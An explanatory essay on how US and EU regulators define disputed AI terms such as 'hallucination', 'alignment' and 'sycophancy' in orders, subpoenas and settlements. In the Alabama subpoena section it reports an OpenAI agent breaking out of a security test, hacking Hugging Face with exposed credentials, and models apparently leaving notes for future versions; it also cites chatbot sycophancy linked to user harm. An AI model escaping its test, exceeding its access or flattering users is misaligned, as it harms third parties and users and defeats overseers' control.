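# How Regulators Turn Contested AI Safety Terms into Enforceable Language

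## What makes a disputed word enforceable

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) describe their products in words that have no settled meaning among engineers, advertisers and lawmakers. They say that an AI model, the trained program behind a chatbot, "hallucinates" when it presents something false or unsupported as fact. They also say that they have put the model through "alignment training", meant to make it behave as intended, and built it from "publicly available data". Regulators, prosecutors and legislatures now want to check statements that contain these words and write legal duties around them, so someone has to define them. Sometimes the law does this, and sometimes an authority makes the company do it.

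Suppose a developer's sales page says, "Our model rarely hallucinates." A law firm buys the product, and the model makes up court decisions that a lawyer then cites to a judge. Whether the sales claim was false depends on what its words mean. "Hallucinates" might cover every false statement, or only those unsupported by the documents the customer gave the model. "Rarely" doesn't specify a rate, and the developer may be counting individual claims while the customer counts whole answers. If one claim in a hundred is invented and each answer contains ten claims, nearly one answer in ten could include an invention.

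### What an enforcer has to prove

In the United States the usual charge would be deception. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer-protection agency, enforces a ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", and the states have similar laws. In its policy statement on deception, the FTC (1983) treats a statement, omission or practice as deceptive if it is likely to mislead a customer acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning likely to affect what the customer buys or does. The agency need not prove actual injury (Fair, 2019).

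The FTC's guidance on food advertising starts the analysis by identifying what an advertisement represents. The ambiguity of "rarely hallucinates" complicates that step but may not protect the developer. If reasonable customers could take a claim in two ways and one is false, the FTC holds the seller liable for the false one, though the enforcer may need a survey or other evidence that customers do read it that way. The agency judges a drug advertisement aimed at doctors by what doctors know, so it would presumably read a page aimed at law firms as lawyers would.

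The developer's best defence is puffery, meaning exaggeration that ordinary customers do not take seriously. "Rarely" is close to puffery. But the FTC rejected this defence for a television antenna sold as an "electronic miracle", because the seller's other inflated claims led customers to take the phrase seriously. A chart of error rates beside the word "rarely" could also lead customers to take it seriously. Materiality is easy to establish because the FTC presumes that express claims are material.

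An enforcer who wants to know what a company meant can issue an investigative demand, usually a subpoena or civil investigative demand, which compels the company to answer questions or hand over documents. Under section 6(b) of its founding statute, the FTC can also order companies to file written reports, even if it does not suspect them of wrongdoing. In September 2025, it sent these "6(b) orders" to companies offering companion chatbots. For the invented sentence, an enforcer could ask what test "rarely" was based on, what the testers counted as a hallucination, and whether anyone had run the test before the page went up. A company can ask a court or the agency to narrow a demand. Once it has answered, it will find it awkward to argue for a different meaning at trial.

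Many cases then end in a settlement order, an agreement that binds the company's future conduct, often without an admission of fault. The FTC uses consent orders, and state attorneys general often use an "assurance of voluntary compliance". Both can define disputed terms. An order might define "hallucination", for this developer, as a citation to a source that does not exist, and forbid the developer to advertise a hallucination rate without a specified test. After that, the enforcer only has to show that the developer breached the order. The order does not bind competitors, who can use the word as before.

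### What a definition does in law

A legal definition must first establish scope, because it determines who owes a duty and when. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) describe in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* how Clearview AI, a US facial recognition company, responded to privacy complaints by arguing that its algorithm and its database of facial data were separate components. They acknowledge that the outcomes depended mostly on differences between national privacy laws, but the argument shows how a company can benefit from a loose definition of "model".

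A definition also gives notice of what the law requires. Under the void-for-vagueness doctrine, US courts can strike down a law that is too unclear to guide behaviour. A definition allocates the burden of proof too, because one side has to establish each element. If "hallucination" means a false statement, the enforcer must prove falsity, but if it means a statement for which the developer can produce no source, the developer has to find one. Finally, a shared definition lets buyers compare firms, which they cannot do with error rates of 1% and 4% if the two companies counted different things.

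Sun and colleagues propose a demanding test for definitions. A non-specialist should be able to decide from the text alone whether something fits the definition, and each element should match a feature that someone can observe or document. They separate conceptual definitions, which explain what a thing is, from operational ones, which let people identify it reliably. "False content presented as fact" is conceptual. An operational counterpart would be "the share of answers to these 1,000 legal questions in which two lawyers find a citation to a case that does not exist". This version is narrower and will go out of date sooner, but two strangers could apply it and get about the same figure.

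### Four ways to fix a term

**The statute defines the word.** A legislature could define "hallucination" as a false statement of fact in a model's output, and ban anyone from advertising a low rate of it without a published test. Disputes under this hypothetical law would be mostly about evidence rather than meaning, although "low" would still need a number. Such a precise law could be harder to pass. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that ambiguous drafting helps a bill to pass, because each legislator can settle on a preferred reading. Legislatures also borrow definitions. The definition of "AI system" in the European Union's AI Act follows wording from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, which wrote it for non-binding use and expressly left liability aside. Sun and colleagues recommend that the statute set only the outer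 boundary and leave the detail to instruments that are easier to amend.

**An agency defines it.** The legislature passes a general duty and a regulator specifies what it requires, perhaps by naming a test and allowing the word "rarely" only when the error rate is below 2%. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) expects that certification criteria from a US AI agency would normally have to go through notice and comment, in which the agency publishes a draft and the public responds before the rule takes effect. There are exemptions for military, foreign-affairs and emergency rules, which might often cover AI regulation. Courts can still strike down the rule, and this has become more likely since 2024, when US judges stopped deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes.

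**The company defines the word, and the definition binds the company.** Suppose a company defines "rarely" in a note under its sales page as fewer than 2% of answers on a named internal test. The enforcer can demand the test records and check them against that figure. This is quick, and nobody in government has to understand the technology better than the company does. The weakness is that the company will choose a test it passes. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, points out that a criterion is not false because its author profits from it, but it is less fit to serve as a public standard. The company also takes a risk, because the FTC warns that fine print may not correct a misleading headline. The note therefore binds the company but not its customers, who may reasonably have understood "rarely" to mean something else.

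**The word stays undefined until a court decides what it means.** If nobody defines "hallucinates", a judge or jury will ask what reasonable law firms took the page to promise. Nobody has to write a definition beforehand, and the court can consider facts that no drafter imagined. But the developer learns the meaning only after it has published the sentence. US consumer law has long left its own central word, "deceptive", open in this way. When the FTC wrote its 1983 statement, its chairman wanted Congress to define the word, one commissioner agreed, and three thought a statutory definition unnecessary.

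### When a rule is cheaper than a standard

These four options reflect an older choice between rules and standards. A rule, such as a threshold of 50 deaths, fixes in advance what counts, while a standard, such as "unreasonable risk", leaves that to later judgment. Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) treats the choice as a question of cost. Rules typically cost more to create, because someone must work out their content beforehand. Standards cost more to use, because each company has to guess what they require and each court has to work it out.

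It follows that the number of uses matters. Let a rule cost $R$ to write and $r$ each time someone applies it, and a standard $S$ and $s$. The rule becomes cheaper after $n$ applications, where

$$n > \frac{R-S}{s-r}$$

To take invented figures, if a rule costs $5 million to write and $10,000 per case, and a standard costs $500,000 to write and $100,000 per case, the rule costs less in total once there are more than 50 cases. This favours a rule for claims about hallucination, which are frequent, and a standard for catastrophes caused by AI, which would be rare and probably each unlike the one before.

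Fast-moving technology changes this calculation. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) applies Kaplow's argument to such technology and finds that costly rulemaking slows adaptation. If a new type of model makes the rule obsolete in two years, the 50 cases have to arise within those two years.

Companies often like specific rules. According to *The Patterns of Digital Deception* (2024), carmakers historically preferred a requirement for airbags or shoulder restraints to a duty to be "reasonably safe" because they could check a car against the requirement before selling it. But a rule has to use something measurable, which may not closely match what people worry about. Early AI thresholds were based on the computation used to train a model: 10^26 operations in President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, and 10^25 in the EU's AI Act. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025)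 calls for pragmatic compromises in setting thresholds, since most risks vary continuously and a threshold draws a line at one point.

### Open texture

Even a precise rule leaves doubtful cases. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates, or a child's electric toy car. Hart called this uncertainty "open texture" and gave two reasons why drafting cannot remove it. Lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts, and so they have never decided what they want in the cases they did not foresee. Whoever rules on the toy car must therefore choose between the child's pleasure and the quiet of the park.

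A law on hallucination would certainly cover an invented court decision, but it may not cover a newspaper's mistake that a model repeats faithfully. The mistake would count if the legislature wanted accurate answers, but not if it only wanted to stop fabrication. Lon Fuller, a critic of Hart, thought purpose mattered even in cases that seem easy. His example was a working military truck set up as a war memorial in a park that bans vehicles. Schauer (2008) explains that Fuller meant the example to challenge the idea that language alone fixes a core of clear cases.

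*Escaping the Agreement Trap* (2026) offers a rare measurement of how much doubt extra detail can remove from rules, in this case those of an internet forum. The experiment ran 37,286 moderation decisions from r/AskReddit, a large question-and-answer community, through the same AI auditor three times and changed only the rule text. With bare rule titles, 18.2% of the decisions were ambiguous. That fell to 8.8% with a layer of detail and to 7.4% with the fullest text. Among decisions to remove a post, the drop was larger, from 32.0% to 10.2%, because a removal needs a specific rule to authorise it. An enforcer is in much the same position. The percentages will not carry over to AI law, because a model did the judging and forum rules are simpler than statutes, but the first layer of detail would plausibly account for most of the reduction there too. Hart argued that fixing a word's meaning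 in advance decides future cases before anyone knows what they involve, so he would have advised against trying to remove the ambiguity that remains.

### Vague words and contested ones

Some disputes over a word persist no matter how much detail drafters add. *Essentially Contested Concepts* (Gallie, 1956) describes a championship without points or judges, where the title goes to whichever team plays best. One team bowls for speed and another for direction. Each has supporters who sincerely consider it the champion, and no general principle can settle the disagreement. Gallie thought "art" and "democracy" were disputed in the same way. One person uses "democracy" to mean the power to vote a government out, another to mean equal access to office, and another to mean constant participation by citizens.

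Gallie set seven conditions for such a concept:

1. It praises an achievement.
2. The achievement has several parts.
3. People can reasonably rank those parts differently.
4. What counts as the achievement can change with circumstances in ways nobody can predict.
5. Each side knows that others dispute its use of the word.
6. All sides trace their use back to an example whose authority they accept.
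7. Their competition plausibly keeps that example alive or improves on it.

The last two separate a contested concept from a muddle, in which people use one word for different things and need only notice it.

By this test, "hallucination" is mostly vague. Nobody defends a competing ideal of it, and a fixed test with a fixed count would end most of the argument. "Publicly available data" is more divisive because developers and copyright owners want it defined differently. Their interests conflict over a loose phrase, and a legislature can settle the conflict by picking a side.

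"Safety" is a better candidate. Calling a system safe praises it, and Fearnley and Habli argue in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* that the word's meaning in AI has expanded to include milder harms and new kinds of harm. Aguilera Briones finds several of Gallie's features in "artificial general intelligence", the industry's term for a machine with broad human-level ability, but leaves open whether the rival camps share an example. The same system can meet one definition of that term and fail another, and more evidence about the system will not necessarily settle the disagreement.

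"Alignment" is the hardest term to place. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) distinguishes three meanings: that a model reliably does the task its users or developers want, that deployed systems do not worsen harmful social trends, and that a future, far more capable AI does not pursue goals of its own against human interests. Reducing hallucinations is progress on the first meaning, but someone worried about the third may object that it only makes the model more competent. So a developer's statement that its training "improved alignment" could be true under one meaning and false under another.

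Yet the three camps differ over what they want to align, as well as how they rank the parts of a single achievement, so it is doubtful that they are disputing the same concept in Gallie's sense. If they are not, much of the dispute over "alignment" is confusion about meaning, which an enforcer can clear up by making the developer say which meaning it intends. Some disagreement would remain, because people will still differ over which social trends are harmful. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026), a review of the research literature, lists five things that papers on the subject often leave unclear: which behaviour they want to align, what value they appeal to, how they turn that value into a measurement, whose views count, and how far the results extend beyond the data. A regulator could ask a company about all five in an investigative demand without taking a position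 on what alignment ought to mean.

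## How investigators ask a developer what its words mean

Whoever drafts an investigative demand has to choose whose definitions to use. If an enforcer asks a chatbot company how many "harmful conversations" it recorded last year without defining the term, the company can choose a definition that keeps the number small. If the enforcer defines the term, the company may reply that it never counted such conversations. Authorities in the United States and Europe have sent AI developers at least six major demands since 2023, and outsiders can read only two in full.

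| Sent | Authority | Recipients | What outsiders can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | FTC | OpenAI | A leaked copy, with redactions and parts missing |
| September 2025 | FTC | Seven chatbot companies | The full text, as a template |
| June 2026 | State attorneys general, led by New York and California | OpenAI | Press reports |
| August 2026 | Alabama attorney general | OpenAI | The full text |
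| August 2026 | EU AI Office | More than thirty developers | Press reports and a lawyer's commentary |
| October 2026 | FTC | OpenAI and Anthropic | Press reports |

### Three techniques in one FTC order

The FTC voted 3–0 to send its 2025 orders on companion chatbots. The *Order to File a Special Report* is 18 pages long, including five pages of definitions and instructions, and it handles disputed words in three ways.

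The FTC imposes its own meaning on some words. A "Negative Impact" is "any actual or potential adverse effect that relates, in whole or in part," to a chatbot's outputs, use, design or software. The definition sets no minimum severity or likelihood, and it doesn't require the chatbot to have caused the effect. A company that thinks of harm as physical injury would still have to report on users who lost sleep. The FTC defines "AI Companion Product or Service" just as broadly, as a generative AI program that can simulate human-like communication, for example by offering emotional support, professional advice or entertainment. A company therefore can't avoid the order by calling its chatbot a homework assistant.

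The company still has to judge which effects are "adverse", but the FTC makes less depend on that judgment by adding a second term, "Common Complaint Topics". These are the ten subjects that come up most in complaints, excluding technical glitches and anything the company already considers a Negative Impact. Suppose a company sees nothing adverse in users becoming emotionally dependent on its chatbot, but users and their parents complain about it often enough to make it one of the ten. The company then has to answer much the same questions about dependence as about a harm it acknowledged.

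The FTC asks the company what it means by other words. It asks for the median, 75th and 95th percentiles of daily chat sessions per user, "and how You define a chat session". The figures would be hard to interpret without that definition. If a teenager writes to a chatbot for 15 minutes, stops for 20, and writes for another 15, a company that ends a session after 10 minutes of silence records two sessions of 15 minutes. A company that waits 30 minutes records one session of 50. The FTC also asks for total minutes per day, a figure that depends much less on where a session ends.

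For safety testing, the FTC's order also requires companies to describe how they developed the "definitions, metrics, or thresholds" they used to decide whether a product met their own standards for release. The order defines "Describe in Detail" to include each material change since January 2022, the date it took effect and the reason for it. A company that loosened a threshold a week before launch would therefore have to tell the FTC, and also give the job title of the person who approved the release.

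The third technique is to adopt categories that the company already uses. Companies must count complaints about outputs by Common Complaint Topic or by any other categories that they or their users assign "in the ordinary course of business". The FTC uses the same phrase for ages, so a company's own age brackets for users under 25 count alongside the official ones. Employees created these categories to run the business, before any investigator took an interest, so the company will struggle to dismiss them later as a misunderstanding. They also take little work to report. But a company that never created a complaint label for self-harm has no count to report, which is one reason the FTC also needs its own broad terms.

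In a statement on the orders, Commissioner Meador cites news reports that Meta had issued guidance letting its chatbots "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". That document would have shown what Meta regarded as an acceptable conversation with a child. The FTC's order demands all such rules and standards, whatever their date.

### Sworn answers and negotiable definitions

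A company official has to swear to the report, and the FTC warns of penalties for filing a false one. If the company can't answer a question fully, it must explain why. It must also hand over the documents it relied on to prepare its answers, so staff can check a definition in the report against them.

Companies can negotiate the definitions. The FTC encourages them to talk to its staff about narrowing the questions, "including any modifications of definitions and instructions". Some definitions need clarifying. For example, the FTC wants usage figures for each "mutually exclusive Age Group", but the groups it lists overlap, because minors (under 18) include both children (under 13) and teens (13 to 17). Staff and companies resolve such problems in private, so the order a company answers may differ from the published text, and the seven companies could each answer a slightly different version.

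Most of the companies' answers may also stay private. The FTC's *Resolution Directing Use of Compulsory Process to Collect Information* presents the inquiry as a study to protect children online. An earlier 6(b) study of AI partnerships involving the largest cloud companies ended in a staff report, which the FTC (2025) announced that January. In the companion chatbot study, the FTC will report confidential commercial information only in aggregate or anonymous form. A parent might learn that companies define a chat session in different ways, but not how any particular company defines one. However, the resolution authorises every kind of compulsory process available to the FTC, so staff could follow up with demands to a particular company.

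### Alabama quotes OpenAI's own words

State attorneys general used a fourth technique in 2026, after an OpenAI agent broke out of a security test in July and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI described the incident in a blog post. The Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007*, issued under the state's deceptive-practices law, defines the "July 2026 Intrusion" as all events described in that post and any related events.

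The drafters added a date to this definition: "as that blog post existed as of August 6, 2026". Without it, OpenAI could have removed an event from the post and then argued that the event was no longer part of the "Intrusion". The definition also includes Hugging Face's technical report as it stood on August 19 and any other unauthorised access by an OpenAI model during July, so it doesn't rely on OpenAI's account alone.

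The requests also use phrases from the post. One is for all materials on the "pre-release AI model" that OpenAI had mentioned. Another concerns models that used "publicly exposed credentials at the account-level on other publicly-available services". Because OpenAI chose these words, it would have little ground to object that they are vague.

Alabama's lawyers altered the quotations and marked their changes with square brackets. OpenAI had apparently been describing one evaluation, but the lawyers changed the phrase to "evaluation[s that] prompt[]" models to "pursue advanced exploitation using complex attack paths". The altered phrase describes a category, and Alabama wants all materials relating to "any current or past" evaluation in it.

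One quotation is weaker than the others because it comes from a Reuters story. Alabama asks about any instance in which a model "left notes apparently for future versions of itself". OpenAI never adopted the word "apparently" or the inference behind it, so it could dispute the description, perhaps by replying that it has found notes but doesn't know whom they were for.

The quotations had already appeared in a letter of August 3, in which the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and fourteen others, including Alabama's, asked OpenAI to preserve its records. The attorneys general went further in that letter and asked OpenAI to stop every internal evaluation that fitted the phrase about "complex attack paths" until it could show that it ran them responsibly. Within weeks, fifteen states were using a sentence written to explain an incident to describe conduct they wanted stopped. OpenAI didn't have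 to comply with the request, but a settlement order could make the same wording binding.

This technique works only on what a company has chosen to publish. It may also lead companies to publish less, or to write future incident reports in language too bland to quote. It doesn't help with words that the company hasn't explained. The Alabama Attorney General asks OpenAI to identify every employee who raised a concern about the "safety or security" of model testing. The request defines "relating to" broadly, as "relevant in any way", but it doesn't define "safety" or "security", so OpenAI has to decide which concerns qualify.

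### The 2023 demand

Three years earlier, the FTC had used OpenAI's own terms in a civil investigative demand to the company, which the *Washington Post* published in July 2023. According to *The FTC’s Investigation of OpenAI* (2023), a newsletter from the law firm Mintz, the demand contained 49 inquiries and requests for 17 classes of documents. The FTC wanted to know whether OpenAI had used unfair or deceptive practices in handling data, or in ways that risked harming consumers, including their reputations.

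In one question, the FTC asked about complaints that OpenAI's models had caused "safety challenges". The phrase came from the GPT-4 System Card, in which OpenAI had described that model's risks. ArentFox Schiff's *Leaked FTC Civil Investigative Demand to OpenAI Provides a Rare Preliminary View* lists these risks, beginning with hallucinations, which OpenAI defined as "producing content that is nonsensical or untruthful in relation to certain sources". The FTC could therefore ask about hallucinations without writing its own definition.

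Borrowing the phrase had a drawback, because OpenAI had written the card to describe risks in general, including disinformation, biased representation and job losses, and many of those risks break no consumer law. In a letter that the Senate Commerce Committee (2023) published, Senator Ted Cruz objected that Congress had not authorised the FTC to pursue harms such as "disinformation". His objection has some force as a warning about what the FTC could later charge, but it is weaker against the question itself, since a complaint about disinformation might still show that OpenAI knew its model was less accurate than it had advertised.

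In 2023, the FTC also asked OpenAI how it decided whether someone was a "public figure" and whether that affected what its models produced about the person. The agency imposed a definition of "Large Language Model", but the law firm Alston & Bird noted that the part of the request containing it never became public, so outsiders can't tell exactly which products the questions covered. How consumers understand a product is central to a deception case, and Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Investigates Possible ChatGPT Harms* reports that the agency requested any research OpenAI had done on how consumers understood its products.

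No outcome of this investigation is publicly known, which isn't unusual. ArentFox Schiff explains that many FTC investigations end without enforcement, and the public seldom hears of one before the agency closes it or brings a case.

### Demands known only from reports

In June 2026 a group of states subpoenaed OpenAI. ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI’s impact on children and vulnerable users* reports that New York and California led the investigation and that New York's attorney general issued the subpoena. *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General* (Goddard, 2026) quotes the *Wall Street Journal*'s list of the subpoena's subjects, which includes advertising, user retention, health data and "model sycophancy".

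"Sycophancy" is the industry's word for a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them, and its meaning is about as unsettled as that of "hallucination". A model that praises a bad poem is sycophantic by most accounts, but it is harder to say whether one that comforts a grieving user is sycophantic too. In their subpoena, the states may have defined the word, asked OpenAI to define it, or quoted it from an OpenAI document. The word may also come from the newspaper's summary and not appear in the subpoena. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* that OpenAI promised to respond "constructively" and that a dozen attorneys general did not answer questions from the Associated Press.

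Almost as little is known about the FTC's latest demands. A spokesperson confirmed to CBS News that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Citing one unnamed source, Curi (2026) reports in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI, Anthropic over consumer harms* that each demand is more than 50 pages long and covers security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials. The source also said the FTC plans to make executives testify. If the source is right about the marketing materials, the FTC will be able to compare what each company told customers about safety with what its staff wrote about the incidents. If executives testify, they will also have to answer follow-up questions about any definition they give, which a written report does not require.

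Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market and fine their developers. Its AI Office sent its first requests for information on August 24. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, they were titled "Simple request for information" but were more complex than the title suggests. The commissioner in charge told Euractiv that the requests dealt with cybersecurity, safety and copyright, but did not name the recipients (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

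*Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), a post on the small Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web, says the letters went to more than thirty recipients. It describes separate sets of questions on safety and copyright, the latter aimed especially at developers that had not published summaries of their training data or joined voluntary talks. It reports that a developer that answers with half-truths risks a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

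The AI Act already defines "general-purpose AI model" and "systemic risk", so the AI Office can use those definitions, and a developer that disagrees with them has to dispute the law itself. A US investigator working under a general ban on deception has no such definitions, which helps explain why the American drafters put so much work into writing them. Without the text of the AI Office's requests, outsiders can't tell whether it also asked developers for their own definitions.

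### How an answer becomes evidence

A hypothetical company advertises a companion chatbot to parents with the line "Teens chat for just 15 minutes at a time." The FTC sends it the 2025 order. The company swears in reply that it ends a session after 10 minutes of silence and that the median session for teenagers lasts 15 minutes, so the advertisement is true by the company's own definition of a session.

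But the company has also had to report total use. Suppose one teenager in twenty spends more than four hours a day with the chatbot. The FTC now has the definition, the two figures and the advertisement. It can argue that parents read "at a time" to mean one sitting, and that they would have wanted to know about a child who sits down sixteen times a day. US courts generally admit a company's own statements as evidence against it, so the FTC would not need an engineer to explain how the company counted sessions. The case is even stronger if internal emails show that the company shortened the cut-off before the advertisement ran.

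Parents never saw the 10-minute rule, so the sworn definition does not decide the case. Its main use is to rule out other explanations. The company can't say at trial that "15 minutes" was an estimate, or that it measured sessions in some other way, without contradicting its own official. ArentFox Schiff made a similar point about the 2023 demand, saying OpenAI's answers could become "enforcement material" if they conflicted with its public statements.

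The evidence can also favour the company. If the company had used the same 10-minute rule since launch, and its research found that parents understood the claim correctly, the sworn report would be a good defence. The FTC might then close the investigation, and the public might never hear about it.

### What a company gains by answering narrowly

A developer that reads a term narrowly usually has fewer documents to search and fewer incidents to report. Sometimes the drafters' own wording makes a narrow reading easy. In the 2025 order, the FTC defines a "User" as someone in the United States who has visited a chatbot through a mobile app or a web browser. This excludes people who talk to it only through a smart speaker, even though the definition of the product includes chatbots on devices. A company could truthfully swear to a user count that leaves them out.

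A careful drafter tries to prevent a developer from reading a term so narrowly that it leaves out relevant incidents. The Alabama Attorney General asks OpenAI for all documents on other "unauthorized intrusions" by its models. OpenAI might want to exclude cases in which a model logged in with a password that someone had left exposed online. Alabama separately asks about incidents in which models found or used credentials on publicly available services, and that request applies whether or not the access was an "intrusion".

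A narrow first answer also leaves a company with less to stay consistent with when other investigators question it. OpenAI received at least four of the six demands in the table. If it tells one authority that "safety" covers any harm to users, it will struggle to tell another that the word covers only physical danger. The FTC's 2025 order requires companies to identify any earlier FTC demand in which they gave the same information, so its staff can look for changes.

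But a narrow definition can backfire when the developer has advertised in broad terms. Suppose a developer claims that its chatbot is "safe for teens" and then swears that its safety tests covered only sexual content. The developer keeps its reported failures low, but it also concedes that it never tested for encouragement of self-harm or for emotional dependence. The FTC expects advertisers to have a reasonable basis for factual claims, and by the developer's own sworn answer, its tests support only part of this one.

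A company's records may contradict a narrow answer. The FTC asks for documents about concerns employees raised, and for the number of complaints in each category the company already uses. A developer that defines harm as physical injury will look evasive if its support staff have spent two years labeling messages "emotional distress".

A company that wants a narrower question is usually better off asking for one. It can object on legal grounds such as privilege, or it can propose a definition to investigators and get their agreement in writing. They may accept because a narrower question leaves them less to read. An agreed definition protects the company from a later charge that it answered incompletely. Adopting the same definition without telling anyone may save as much work, but investigators could discover it by comparing the answer with the documents.

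## "Hallucination": what counts as an error, and out of how many

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that drafts summaries of patients' records for hospital staff. Its advertising put the software's "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and its "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000, which is the same number. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that at least four major Texas hospitals used the product and that Pieces had generated more than 5.4 million summaries. In September 2024, Texas attorney general Ken Paxton settled with Pieces over these claims and called the settlement the first of its kind.

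### What Pieces agreed to

The settlement is an assurance of voluntary compliance, and it doesn't cap the number of errors. When Pieces advertises a metric for its generative AI, it must either disclose what the metric means and how it calculated the figure, or hire an independent auditor to assess the product. (US securities regulators expect a similar disclosure when a company reports a metric it invented to investors.) According to Legal Newsline, Pieces also agreed to make sure hospital staff know how much to rely on the software.

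Texas therefore left the definition to Pieces. Under the disclosure option, a hospital can see whether "severe" means an error that harmed a patient or one that might have. The company can still pick a flattering definition, but it must publish the one it picks.

Pieces told the HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and that it had stated its hallucination rate accurately. It also said that Paxton's press release misrepresented the agreement. Healthcare Dive quotes the release as calling the metrics "likely inaccurate", which is stronger than the wording of the filed agreement. Pieces stressed that the agreement was not a financial settlement. The agreement runs for five years, but Paxton's office can rescind it after one year if Pieces asks.

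Paxton and Pieces could both have been right if the rate was accurate for what Pieces meant by "severe hallucination" but hospitals understood the phrase more broadly.

### Four definitions, tried out in a hospital

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, define a hallucination as a plausible falsehood. They treat it as one kind of error, distinct from others such as misspellings. In one example, they asked a model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

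They also mention a common alternative, counting any output that has no basis in the training data or the prompt as a hallucination. *Innovation* (2026) uses a strict version of this, taken from earlier theoretical work by Kalai and Santosh Vempala. Under this version, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if and only if it produces statements that are absent from Wikipedia, whether or not they are true.

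The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) prefers the word "confabulation", partly because "hallucination" attributes a human experience to software. Its *Generative AI Profile* (2024) applies the word to false content that a system presents confidently, and also to output that departs from the prompt or contradicts the system's earlier output in the same conversation.

The broadest of the four definitions comes from Italy's competition authority, AGCM, which also enforces consumer law. In its decision on the Chinese developer DeepSeek, AGCM (2025) defined hallucinations as situations in which a model responds to a user's input with "inaccurate, misleading or invented" information. It used the same wording in its case against the French developer Mistral.

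The table applies the four definitions to software like Pieces's. For the source-based definition, it treats the patient's record as the source.

| What the summary contains | Plausible falsehood (Kalai and colleagues) | Absent from the source (*Innovation*) | Confabulation (NIST) | Inaccurate, misleading or invented (AGCM) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An operation that never happened and isn't in the record | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
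| A wrong blood type, copied faithfully from the record | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| A correct diagnosis that appears nowhere in the record | No | Yes | Probably | Arguably, as "invented" |
| Only true statements, but no mention of a penicillin allergy | No | No | Doubtful | Yes, as "misleading" |
| "The patient may have had a stroke", with no basis for it | Doubtful | Yes | Doubtful, because of "may" | Yes |

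The source-based definition is the easiest to check, because a reviewer needs only the summary and the record. To find the wrong blood type, someone would have to test the patient's blood. But a hospital would probably worry most about the missing allergy, which only the Italian definition clearly covers. It does so through the word "misleading", the word two reviewers are most likely to apply differently.

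The Italian definition also treats plain inaccuracy as hallucination. If a chatbot gives last year's train times, AGCM would count that as a hallucination. This suits an authority deciding whether consumers need a warning, because an outdated timetable can make someone miss a train just as an invented one can. The definition is less useful to an engineer, because outdated facts call for newer data, while Kalai and colleagues trace many invented ones to tests that reward guessing.

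### Flattery and "delusional outputs"

On December 9, 2025, a coalition of state Attorneys General (2025) wrote to thirteen AI companies about "sycophantic and delusional outputs", citing suicides, a murder and people hospitalised for psychosis. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* lists the signatories and the January 16, 2026 deadline for the companies to commit to changes.

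The attorneys general define a "delusional output" as one that is "either false or likely to mislead the user", and they include anthropomorphic outputs. They quote a chatbot that told a user, "I'm REAL, and I'm sitting here blushing". By this definition, even a wrong train time is a delusional output, although the term suggests only conversations that feed a user's delusions. The letter asks companies to notify users exposed to "potentially harmful" delusional outputs, and to recall products if they can't stem "dangerous" ones. Because the definition is so broad, these two adjectives set almost all the limits on the companies' duties, and the letter defines neither.

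In the same letter, the attorneys general define sycophancy as when a model "single-mindedly pursues human approval". The signs include overly flattering answers, validating doubts, fuelling anger, and reinforcing negative emotions "in ways that were not intended". Elsewhere they give much the same list and cite a May 2025 post in which OpenAI explained an update that had made its model flattering. OpenAI was describing an accident, so "not intended" made sense there. In a definition, the phrase leaves a gap, because a developer that intended its chatbot to influence users' emotions could argue that the definition doesn't cover it.

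Some researchers would count sycophancy as a kind of hallucination. Li, Yi and Chen (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, include flattery, a "subservient tone" and oversimplification in their taxonomy, alongside invented sources and factual errors. They worry that regulators focus too much on accuracy, because people check a model less as it makes fewer mistakes, and the mistakes that remain may do more damage. This is a good reason to regulate more than the error rate, but it doesn't justify combining every kind of problem into one rate, since a figure that added obsequious sentences to invented operations would be of little use to a hospital.

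Falsehood and sycophancy also need different tests. A reviewer finds a falsehood by comparing an answer with the facts. A tester can check for sycophancy by asking the same question twice, once as someone hoping for a yes and once as someone hoping for a no, and seeing whether the answer changes. A model can fail both tests at once, for example by agreeing with a nurse's wrong diagnosis in order to please. But a model that praises a user's correct diagnosis too warmly is sycophantic without saying anything false about the patient.

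### One set of errors, four rates

In an example with invented figures, reviewers test software like Pieces's on 10,000 summaries of 25 sentences each, or 250,000 sentences in total. They find 300 false sentences across 240 summaries. Two of these sentences, in different summaries, contain severe errors.

| What the company counts | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries with any false sentence | 240 ÷ 10,000 | 2.4%, or about 1 in 42 |
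| False sentences | 300 ÷ 250,000 | 0.12%, or about 1 in 833 |
| Summaries with a severe error | 2 ÷ 10,000 | 0.02%, or 1 in 5,000 |
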